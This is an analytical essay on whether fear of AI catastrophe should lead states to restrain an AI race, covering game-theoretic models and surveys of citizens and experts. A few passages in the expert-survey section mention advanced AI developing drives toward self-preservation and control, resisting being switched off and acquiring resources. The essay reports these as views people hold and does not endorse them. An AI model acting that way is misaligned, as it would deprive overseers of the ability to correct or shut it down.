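A smaller game, with invented numbers, shows when fear of catastrophe should lead a state to hold back. Two states each choose racing or restraint. Winning the race is worth 10, losing it −10, a catastrophe −100 to both, and mutual restraint 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. In the low-risk version, one state racing alone carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and two racing together carry 10 percent. In the high-risk version, the figures are 20 and 22 percent. For example, a state that races alone at low risk has an expected payoff of $0.95\times 10 - 0.05\times 100 = 4.5$.

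| Own choice | Low risk, rival restrains | Low risk, rival races | High risk, rival restrains | High risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0 | −14.5 | 0 | −28 |
| Race | 4.5 | −10 | −12 | −22 |

At low risk, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets −10, although both would prefer mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and according to the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the familiar argument that "if we don't build it, they will" has this structure.

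At high risk, restraint is better if the rival restrains itself, and racing is better if the rival races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. If $p$ is the probability that the rival restrains itself, restraint pays when

$$-28(1-p) > -12p - 22(1-p)$$

which holds for any $p$ above one third. Two people can therefore both put the risk of racing alone at 20 percent and still disagree. The one who thinks the rival is as likely as not to hold back should favour restraint (−14 against −17). The one who gives it a 20 percent chance should favour racing (−20 against −22.4).

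How strongly a higher risk favours restraint depends on what the rival does. If the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice once racing carries a risk above about 9 percent. If the rival is already racing, the choice depends mainly on how much danger a second racer adds. When the rival alone creates a 20 percent risk, joining the race is the better choice as long as the combined risk stays below 28 percent. If a second racer adds no danger, joining is the better choice even when the risk is 99 percent, because staying out wouldn't lower it.

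Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, an unreviewed preprint, fix the risk at 15 percent for whichever racing state wins and vary everything else. Let $C$ be the badness of losing control of superintelligence, measured against the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give three results:

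- Below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each should pause if the other does and race if the other does.
- Above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does.

States with unequal chances of winning may choose differently even when they agree on the risk. If both put the probability of catastrophe at 15 percent, $C=2$, and the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning on equal terms, the leader should pause and the laggard should race. Their choices also depend on how bad catastrophe would be compared with defeat, and on who is ahead.

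Roussel and colleagues present this as support for a moratorium, but a state that pauses in their model can still win the race safely. Such a pause is closer to slow, careful development than to an international halt, so the model probably understates what a state would give up in a halt.

### What the rival believes about the danger

Suppose one government accepts the high-risk figures in the two-state game while its rival accepts the low-risk ones. The rival will race whatever the first government does. A frightened government that knows this should race too, since by its own figures it loses 22 if it races and 28 if it holds back.

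The same can happen when both governments are frightened. If both accept the high-risk figures but each thinks the other accepts the low-risk ones, both expect the other to race, and both race. Each then gets −22 when it could have had 0. Better evidence about AI wouldn't help, because they already agree about the danger. They lack evidence about each other's beliefs. Even if one government learns that its rival is afraid, the rival may still race if it thinks the first government is not. Emery-Xu and colleagues raise a similar possibility about decisiveness, that a state might cut corners because it thinks its *rival* expects small leads to decide the race, even if it doubts this itself.

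At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor did the same. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) tries to explain why. In its model, two firms develop a technology that grows more dangerous as it advances, and a firm that stops cannot start again. While the risk is low compared with the profits from going further, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

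In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms stop racing if both are rational, each knows that the other is, and each can see immediately when the other stops, though a firm without competitors might stop earlier. If each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, it can be rational for both to race forever, which ends in certain disaster. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both are rational. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, endless racing becomes very unlikely. Faster detection can do harm at first, because a firm that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second.

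In a later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and resume development while safety research catches up. Of the two patterns, racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, and only pacing is at high risk. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, so firms with identical beliefs about the technology could end up doing either. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but it doesn't remove the racing equilibrium, even when it is nearly as fast as the fastest possible development. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

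*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence that people behave as these models suggest. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress but added to a risk that could reach at most 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, and attitudes to risk alone didn't explain them. However, unsafe choices endangered only the participant who made them. An AI catastrophe would also harm the player who had been careful, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a shared danger.

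### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the usual case for an American superintelligence project make a race self-defeating. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage decisive enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are rational, understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

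One danger of racing is war. If China understood that an American project could leave it defenceless, it would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this danger if China were unaware of what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but something that large would be hard to conceal. China might also hold off from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that no time remained for safety. Tighter security against espionage would make it harder for China to keep up, but would also give it more reason to attack.

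The next danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve so suddenly that others can't catch up, and that control methods are most likely to fail under those conditions. They don't estimate the probability of losing control.

Finally, a project meant to protect liberal democracy could end it, because the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

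From this they conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each side and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0. Each side does better by cooperating if the chance that the other will cooperate is above one ninth, so verification that the other side is keeping the agreement could be far from perfect. They also think verification would be feasible, because the huge data centres needed for superintelligence are visible from outside and differ from most civilian uses of AI.

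But much depends on how states value defeat. Katzke and Futerman's realist state regards being at an adversary's mercy as being as bad as extinction. If the penalty for losing is 100 rather than 10 in the high-risk version of the two-state game, restraint requires a 78 percent chance that the rival holds back, up from 33 percent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a model that also treats defeat and extinction as equally bad, but concedes that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. It suggests that a more realistic value could make cheating more tempting in some cases, because losing a race would matter less. A lower penalty for defeat can evidently encourage either restraint or cheating.

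Katzke and Futerman even give an example in which a state should race. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, a realist would expect it to go ahead. An agreement that reduced the Chinese risk below 10 percent would reverse the choice.

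*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the best formal answer to *The Manhattan Trap*. In its model of a race to AGI, each side would suffer a shared catastrophe whether it moved first or second, so the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice between the two. Only the fear of coming second remains, which is why a side might join a race even at 99 percent risk. A large enough disaster therefore need not deter both sides, though many people assume it must.

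The argument for racing works if the rival will go ahead regardless and a second racer adds little danger, but not if one side's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back, because restraint can then prevent the catastrophe altogether. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a government can't treat the rival's behaviour as given. The dispute thus depends on how far each side can influence and monitor the other, which neither side's p(doom) can settle. The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* also has a gap, because a threat to liberal democracy gives a one-party state no reason to hold back, and a leader who expected to control the system might welcome the power.

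### Companies, voters, partial deals and mistakes

Companies build the most advanced AI systems, so a model of two unified states that either race or stop is a simplification. A company's losses from a catastrophe also differ from society's. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted harm to others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Whether someone sees a game with two players or many may depend on whether they think governments can restrain their own companies. A 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), found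 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Governments are also divided internally. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration faces an election every four years and may give up a long-term national interest to win it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay in the newsletter *AI Prospects*, adds that within a single government, military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and politicians can interpret the same uncertainty differently. So when a state tries to work out whether its rival fears AI, the rival may have no single view.

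Models that allow only racing or stopping also leave out most of what diplomats could negotiate. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, continued development with more attention to safety, though they expect it to be rational only in a narrow range of conditions. *The IAEA Solution* models a partial bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because each side does better by keeping it. Someone who thinks a full halt would collapse could still support such a deal, whatever their p(doom).

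The two-state game's most serious omission may be mistakes. A state in the game needs only a probability that its rival will hold back, but a real agreement also has to survive false alarms. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly reporting a violation, the chance of at least one false report in ten years is about 40 percent. A false report could start a race, because in a trust dilemma each side should race once it believes the other is racing. The newsletter essay warns that precautions that seem reasonable to one side can look like aggression to the other.

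More intrusive inspection would reduce such errors, but it can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of this trade-off. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a favourable case for arms control because the data centres it requires are easy to spot. But they accept in a footnote that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed.

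## What surveys of citizens show

Unlike the states in these models, real governments have to consider what their citizens want, and Americans who think AI is dangerous are much more likely than others to want it slowed or banned. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted from May to July 2023, whose respondents closely matched the census on age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and region. Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI development and at 0.64 with support for bans. These correlations come close to refuting the claim that beliefs about risk are unrelated to policy preferences.

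### Fear of AI and support for a ban

Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Bullock and colleagues averaged the answers into three scales.

| Scale | Statement, shortened | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 3.86 |
| Perceived risk | AI may harm me personally | 4.39 |
| Perceived risk | AI may harm people in the USA | 4.94 |
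| Perceived risk | AI may harm future generations | 5.07 |
| Slowing AI | I support public campaigns to slow AI | 4.88 |
| Slowing AI | I support government regulation that slows AI | 4.90 |
| Slowing AI | I oppose government regulation that slows AI (scored in reverse) | 3.40 |
| Bans | I support banning the development of smarter-than-human AGI | 4.66 |
| Bans | I support a global ban on data centres able to train smarter-than-human AI | 4.64 |
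| Bans | I support a global ban on developing sentience in AI | 4.82 |

Only one of the four risk statements is about catastrophe, and it got the least agreement. Someone who worries about scams or losing a job could agree with the other three. Respondents gave no probabilities, so the scale measures something broader and vaguer than p(doom). Because the published results use the average of the four answers, they don't show whether fear of extinction predicts support for a ban better or worse than fear of ordinary harm.

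The link remains after accounting for other differences between people. The next table shows how much support changes, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. The calculation also controls for age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, political orientation and how often people encounter AI.

| Predictor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
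|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be chance) |

Together, these variables explain 46 percent of the variation in support for each policy. Perceived risk alone would explain 36 percent of the variation in support for slowing AI and 41 percent for bans (the squares of the two correlations), so the other variables add 10 percentage points for slowing AI and 5 for bans.

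That still leaves plenty of individual disagreement. If perceived risk and support for bans both followed a normal distribution, about 28 percent of people above the median on perceived risk would be below the median on support for bans.

### How the wording may inflate the link

Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Agreeing with a risk statement always counts as fear, and agreeing with a ban statement always counts as support, so this tendency alone would produce a correlation between the two scales.

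A rough model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a share $a$ of the variation in each scale comes from the tendency to agree and the rest from people's real views. If the tendency has nothing to do with those views, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = a + (1-a)\,r_{\text{views}}$$

With $a = 0.2$, an observed correlation of 0.64 would mean a real one of 0.55.

The reversed statement in the slowing scale offers a partial check. People who habitually agree with statements will agree both that government should slow AI and that it shouldn't. These answers cancel out, so averaging the scale's three items should remove two-thirds of the tendency. If habitual agreement produced most of the link, perceived risk should correlate much more weakly with the slowing scale than with the ban scale, but the correlations are close, at 0.60 and 0.64 respectively. Assuming that people's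 real views on risk are equally linked to both policies, this difference fits $a \approx 0.1$ and a real correlation of about 0.60. With $a = 0.2$, the correlation with the slowing scale should have been about 0.56.

The habit of agreeing with survey statements probably inflates the correlation a little but does not create it. Random noise weakens the correlation. Bullock and colleagues put the reliability of the scales at 0.88 for risk and 0.79 for bans, and correcting for this would raise the correlation from 0.64 to about 0.77. That figure is probably too high, because habitual agreement also makes a scale look more reliable than it is.

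Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's focus on AI risk and safety may have steered respondents. They also note that measuring fear and policy preferences in the same questionnaire can make the two look more closely linked than they are. They ran a standard check for this and found that no single factor accounted for most of the variation in the answers, but they concede that such checks aren't definitive. A survey taken at one moment also can't show which attitude came first. People who already dislike AI companies may endorse a ban and then agree that AI is dangerous because that belief fits their position.

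### What a question about a global ban leaves out

Agreement with the three ban statements does not show that fear of AI leads people to favour international governance, even though two of the statements specify a *global* ban. Respondents were never asked to choose between a global ban and a national one, or between a ban and a race. Someone who would be just as happy with an American law could agree with all three statements.

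More importantly, a question about supporting a global ban prompts people to imagine one that exists and works. This is equivalent to setting $q$, the probability that the treaty holds, to 1 in the earlier treaty example. Two people who disagree about whether a real treaty would hold could both support the imaginary one. So even with a correlation of 0.64, worried people could be sharply split over what their government should do.

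The statements also don't mention the downsides of a ban, so the answers don't show whether people would still think one worthwhile if it slowed medical progress or let a rival catch up. A person might also support the ban on sentient AI in the third statement out of concern for the AI, without fearing it.

### Trust in those who would do the regulating

The American survey measured trust in government with a single question about AI. Among respondents with the same trust in AI companies and AI systems and the same level of fear, a one standard deviation increase in trust in government went with a small increase, of 0.08, in support for both policies. Across all respondents, however, people who trusted governments more were less likely to support slowing development (a correlation of −0.28). They were also much more likely to trust AI companies (0.68) and AI systems (0.62), and people who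 trust those see less need for restrictions.

The coefficient is larger, at 0.16 for slowing AI and 0.12 for bans, when Bullock and colleagues combine that question with two others, which asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI development and can enforce the rules effectively. The combined measure is still a weak predictor compared with perceived risk. But the larger coefficient suggests that believing governments can regulate AI effectively may matter more than general warmth towards them. This would be an intervening belief, close to the $q$ of the treaty example, although the survey asked about governments' power in general and not about agreements between them.

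Americans who saw more risk in AI also had less trust in governments (−0.31) and AI companies (−0.39). The people who most want restraint therefore tend to have less confidence in the institutions that would have to impose it.

### Making people choose

Researchers have to make people choose between alternatives to find out what kind of governance they want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) did this in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* with a conjoint experiment, in which people compare invented proposals whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

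Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three features:

- Its purpose was either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both. For instance, a person might choose between national safety rules written by governments and international innovation rules written by firms. Because the features vary at random, the difference in how often people choose proposals with and without a feature measures its average effect. Respondents therefore don't need to say how much each feature influenced them, which few could do exactly.

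The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance of being chosen. Sampling error is about 1.5 points either way in China, Germany and the United States, a little more in Brazil and roughly 3 in the other countries.

| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
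| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

On average, the purpose of the rules mattered about four times as much to respondents as the level at which they applied. Americans clearly preferred rules aimed at safety but were indifferent between national and international ones, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules. A halt would most need the agreement of these two countries. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this pattern to trade and environmental politics, where public preferences also tend to reflect a country's competitive position. Their explanation is plausible, but the sample includes only two leading AI powers, so any other difference between them and the remaining five countries could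 also explain the results.

The countries that most want safety do not necessarily most want international rules. The British had the strongest preference for safety but only a modest one for international rules, while the reverse was true in India.

The preference for international rules is also rather weakly held. People chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8 percent of the time, nearly 12 points more often than the second. That gap is four times the effect of the international label, though it doesn't bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. The preference for international rules was also about 3 points stronger when a topic came last in the survey than when it came first. Respondents may have been forming their views as they went, or getting tired.

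The international level mattered most for warfare, where it added 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people see military AI as a danger that crosses borders. If so, a survey about superintelligence, where the feared harm would be global, might find more support for international rules than this one did.

### What perceived risk predicts in the experiment

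Before seeing any proposals, respondents rated AI's implications for society on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Lundgren and Tallberg then compared people on the two sides of the scale, leaving out those in the middle. Those who saw AI mainly as a risk had a substantially stronger preference for safety over innovation.

According to the study's supplement, perceived risk had less effect on whether people preferred government or firms, and national or international rules. This result appears in a graph, with no figure for the difference. If each of the two groups made up a third of the sample, a difference between them of less than about 2 points in the effect of the international label would be hard to tell from chance. Perceived risk could therefore still have a small effect on whether people prefer national or international rules.

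The supplement also shows that the international label helped safety and innovation proposals about equally (the difference was −0.4 points and not statistically significant). If people thought safety rules in particular needed international agreement, the label should have helped safety proposals more. Based on the coefficients for all seven countries, a safety proposal with government authority would be chosen about 59 percent of the time at the international level and 56 percent at the national level. For Americans, both figures are about 60 percent. In China, they are 54 percent at the international level and 58 percent at the national level.

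Internationalism, the willingness to cooperate with other countries on global problems even if it means giving up some national sovereignty, did predict the preferred level. International rules had a sizeable advantage among respondents who agreed with that idea and essentially none among those who disagreed. Trust in the United Nations made a modest difference in the same direction, while left-right ideology made little difference to any of the three choices.

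This may be close to a tautology, since people who like international cooperation will naturally like it for AI too. But it also suggests that many people carry over their view of international rules from the rest of politics, and that a higher or lower estimate of AI risk probably wouldn't change it much. Across the whole sample, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly *less* internationalist (a correlation of −0.09), though a correlation that small, pooled over seven very different countries, may mean little.

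Education and status made no clear difference either. Respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job cared less about safety than people with none of these and were keener on government authority, but they were about as keen on international rules. (Whether AI and security specialists differ from the public is a matter for the next section.)

### Why the link with regulation was so weak

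In the same seven-country data, agreement that AI requires regulation has a correlation of only 0.11 with perceived risk, compared with 0.23 with internationalism. The 0.11 looks hard to reconcile with the 0.60 and 0.64 from the American survey.

Part of the explanation is probably that people were agreeing to regulation in general. Someone optimistic about AI can still want rules on privacy or product safety, and average support was well above the midpoint in every country. Slowing or banning AI is a much stronger measure. If fear mainly determines how much restriction people want, it should predict support for a ban much better than support for regulation in general.

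China also lowers the correlation. Its respondents were the most optimistic of the seven countries and the most supportive of regulation, so including them weakens a link that may be stronger within each country. Each attitude was also measured with a single question, which gives a noisier result than averaging several. If half the variation in each answer were noise, a true correlation of 0.22 would show up as 0.11.

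The relationship also isn't linear, so a simple correlation misses part of it. With age, education, trust and other differences held constant, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point regulation question than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Those in the middle scored 0.21 points lower than the people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. The middle group may include many people who have no particular view of AI and so no strong wish to regulate it.

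The risk question used a scale from opportunity to risk, so it also forced respondents to treat the two as opposites. Someone who expects AI either to cure cancer or to end civilization has no obvious place on that scale and might choose the middle. Someone who expects AI to have little effect might also choose the middle, but these two people would probably want very different policies.

### Fear of AI and support for military AI

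Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) avoided this problem in *Beyond Killer Robots* by measuring perceived risks and benefits separately. From late January to early March 2026, they surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Before the survey began, they registered the prediction that people who saw more risk in AI would be less supportive of its military use.

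Respondents rated six uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from analysing satellite images, through identifying targets for air strikes, to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The risk scale covered unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and existential threats to humanity.

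Contrary to the prediction, each additional point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.12). A one standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with 0.13 points more support, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation of the support scale.

| Predictor | Change in support per one-point increase |
|---|---|
| Perceived benefits of AI | 0.45 |
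| Acceptance of military force | 0.17 |
| Perceived risks of AI | 0.10 |
| Confidence in the international order | 0.10 |
| Moral opposition to lethal autonomous weapons | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Trust in China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly | −0.02 (borderline) |

The effect of perceived risk is small. A person who moves from 3 to 6 on the risk scale would be expected to move up by about 0.3 points on support for military AI, whereas the same change in perceived benefits would add 1.35 points. But even an effect of zero would have counted against the idea that fearing a technology makes people want armies to have less of it.

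The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular use in every country, but people who saw AI in general as more dangerous still supported it more, by 0.19 points per standard deviation of perceived risk. Moral opposition to these weapons in particular predicted lower support, with an effect of about the same size (−0.17).

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. These people fear AI because they think it is powerful, expect other countries to build military AI anyway, and conclude that their own country needs it too. The same reasoning leads a frightened state to join a race in the two-state game. If this explanation is correct, the finding is a direct example of fear of AI leading people to support more of it.

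### Other explanations for the result

There are several less dramatic explanations, and the survey can't choose between them.

The 0.10 comes from a calculation that holds perceived benefits constant. It compares people who are equally enthusiastic about AI and finds that the more worried ones are more supportive of military AI. In the population, though, worried people may also be less enthusiastic. Ignoring the other predictors, the uncorrected effect of one standard deviation of perceived risk would be

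$$0.13 + 0.63\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between perceived risks and benefits and 0.63 is the effect of one standard deviation of perceived benefits. If $\rho$ is about −0.2, the uncorrected effect is zero. If it is −0.4, worried people are *less* supportive of military AI on average, even though fear has a positive coefficient. A campaigner who wants to know how frightened voters will react would need the uncorrected figure.

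The wording of the risk statements may matter here too, because they all describe AI as highly consequential. One, for example, is that AI will help parties manipulate voters more successfully. Somebody who thinks AI is overhyped would disagree with such statements and might also see little point in giving it to the military. Jungherr and colleagues raise this possibility, and a related one, that people more familiar with AI see both more risk and more benefit in it.

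Another possible explanation is that some respondents give high ratings to whatever they are asked about. Two of the survey's other results fit this explanation. The researchers had expected support for military AI to be higher among people with less confidence in the international order, but it was higher among those with more confidence. People who were more morally opposed to lethal autonomous weapons were also slightly more supportive of the three non-lethal uses. The polling company Ipsos removed 1,388 respondents for answering too fast or too uniformly and another 241 for failing attention checks, which should have reduced the problem but may not have eliminated it.

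Many people had no settled view. In France, only 567 of the 1,000 respondents rated all six military uses of AI, and in Germany, Italy and Britain about two-thirds did. Jungherr and colleagues estimated the missing ratings statistically to keep respondents with incomplete answers in the analysis.

If people want military AI because they fear what rivals will do with theirs, as the strategic explanation holds, those who distrust the rivals should want it more. The data only partly support this. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were somewhat more supportive. But trust in China made no detectable difference in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan, where one would most expect it to. I would find the strategic explanation more convincing if fear of AI had raised support mainly among people who distrusted a rival, but the published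 models don't test this.

Support for military AI is only a rough measure of support for an AI race. A person could approve of the military using AI to plan evacuation routes and still want a treaty against superintelligence.

### Why totals can mislead

National averages can make people's views look contradictory when no individual holds both, and they can also hide contradictions that many individuals do hold. On a seven-point scale, British respondents to the military survey averaged 5.39 on the risks of AI and 4.61 on the appropriateness of its military use. It is fair to say that Britons as a group fear AI and accept it in the armed forces, but these two averages alone don't show whether the same people hold both views.

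The same problem arises with percentages in opinion polls. Suppose 60 percent of a country wants a pause in AI development and 55 percent doesn't want to fall behind a rival. If $A$ and $B$ are the two shares, the share of people who hold both views can be anything from

$$\max(0,\;A+B-1)\quad\text{to}\quad\min(A,B)$$

which here means anything from 15 to 55 percent. At the low end, the country contains two camps that want opposite policies. At the high end, nearly everyone who wants to keep up with the rival would also like a pause, presumably one that the rival observes too. A government that could negotiate such a pause would have a popular policy in the second country and a bitter fight in the first.

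Researchers can tell these countries apart by varying what they tell people about the rival. Some experiments and surveys suggest that such context matters. Heinrich and Witko, as summarized by Bullock and colleagues, found that drawing attention to job losses from automation raised support for AI regulation among people who knew more about technology. Jungherr and colleagues cite research by DiGiuseppe and others that links perceived competition and adversaries' behaviour to greater support for autonomous and AI-enabled weapons.

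A survey could test the argument about races by telling a random half of respondents that China had accepted an inspected pause and the other half that China had refused, then asking everyone whether their own country should pause. If people reason like the states in the two-state game, the news should change the answers of those who see a high risk and make little difference to the others. A respondent who would pause whatever China did might reject the race on principle or might think that a second racer makes the danger much worse, so the survey would also need to ask why.

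## What surveys of experts show

Specialists should be a better test than citizens of whether beliefs about risk settle policy preferences, because many of them have thought about AI risk for years and already have some idea what a treaty involves. But no published survey seems to have asked the same specialists how likely a catastrophe is under each policy, whether a treaty would hold, and which policy they want. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, national security experts did compare the risk with the most they would accept, but only for one aim, the continued pursuit of AI leadership. Other researchers have mostly asked different groups about risk, policy and the prospects of a treaty.

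### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also chose when "we" should build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

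The answers formed two clusters. People in the first expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own, and they tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. They wanted AGI sooner. People in the second expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they wanted to wait longer.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
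|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

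The shares of respondents who agreed with the third and fifth statements add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent agreed with both. Some experts therefore think the danger is exaggerated but still want their colleagues to worry about it.

Field's question about how soon respondents want AGI is the closest the survey comes to a policy question, and the answers correlate strongly with views on how serious the risk is. Those who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average score of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. As with the American public, people who were more afraid tended to want more restraint. But a supporter of an international halt could choose "eventually, but not soon", and so could someone who wants a slow, well-guarded national project. An optimist could choose "as fast as possible", as could a frightened person who expects a rival to get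 there first. The published results include no question about treaties and no probabilities of catastrophe.

Many respondents hardly knew the AI safety literature. One of its concepts is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and acquire resources. Only 21 percent knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard the phrase. People more familiar with it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement.

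The evidence for this is thin. The correlation is −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers, and people who already worry about AI presumably read more about it. A handful of respondents may also have produced most of the correlation. Safety researchers were about 9 percent of the sample, or some ten people at most, and Field found most of them through the Cambridge fellowship that hosted the project. They scored about 1.45 standard deviations below everyone else on the "overstated" statement. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is a guess, the gap between them and everyone else would by itself give a correlation of

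$$0.093\times 0.907\times(-1.45)\times 1.5 \approx -0.18$$

Field also gave each respondent one of four texts at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, but only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

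### How fast AI researchers want to go

Other surveys also find researchers divided over speed. Tech Brew (2025) reports one in which four in ten AI researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent wanted to push ahead. The Romanian news site Playtech.ro, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, reports that the outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026 and that almost four in ten wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what is probably the same poll and says more than half favoured slowing or stopping.

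The Cybernews poll also asked about risk. About 30 percent of respondents found it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. The same people answered the questions about risk and policy, but Playtech.ro gives only the totals for each. If 64 percent see a plausible major risk and 39 percent want a slowdown, the share who hold both views could be anything from 3 to 39 percent. Cybernews could find the actual share by cross-tabulating the answers.

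The totals show that at least about a tenth of respondents want a slowdown without expecting a bad outcome overall, since only 29 percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be bad. They may be worried about a small chance of disaster, or about lesser harms. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its headline question with "our survey suggests not".

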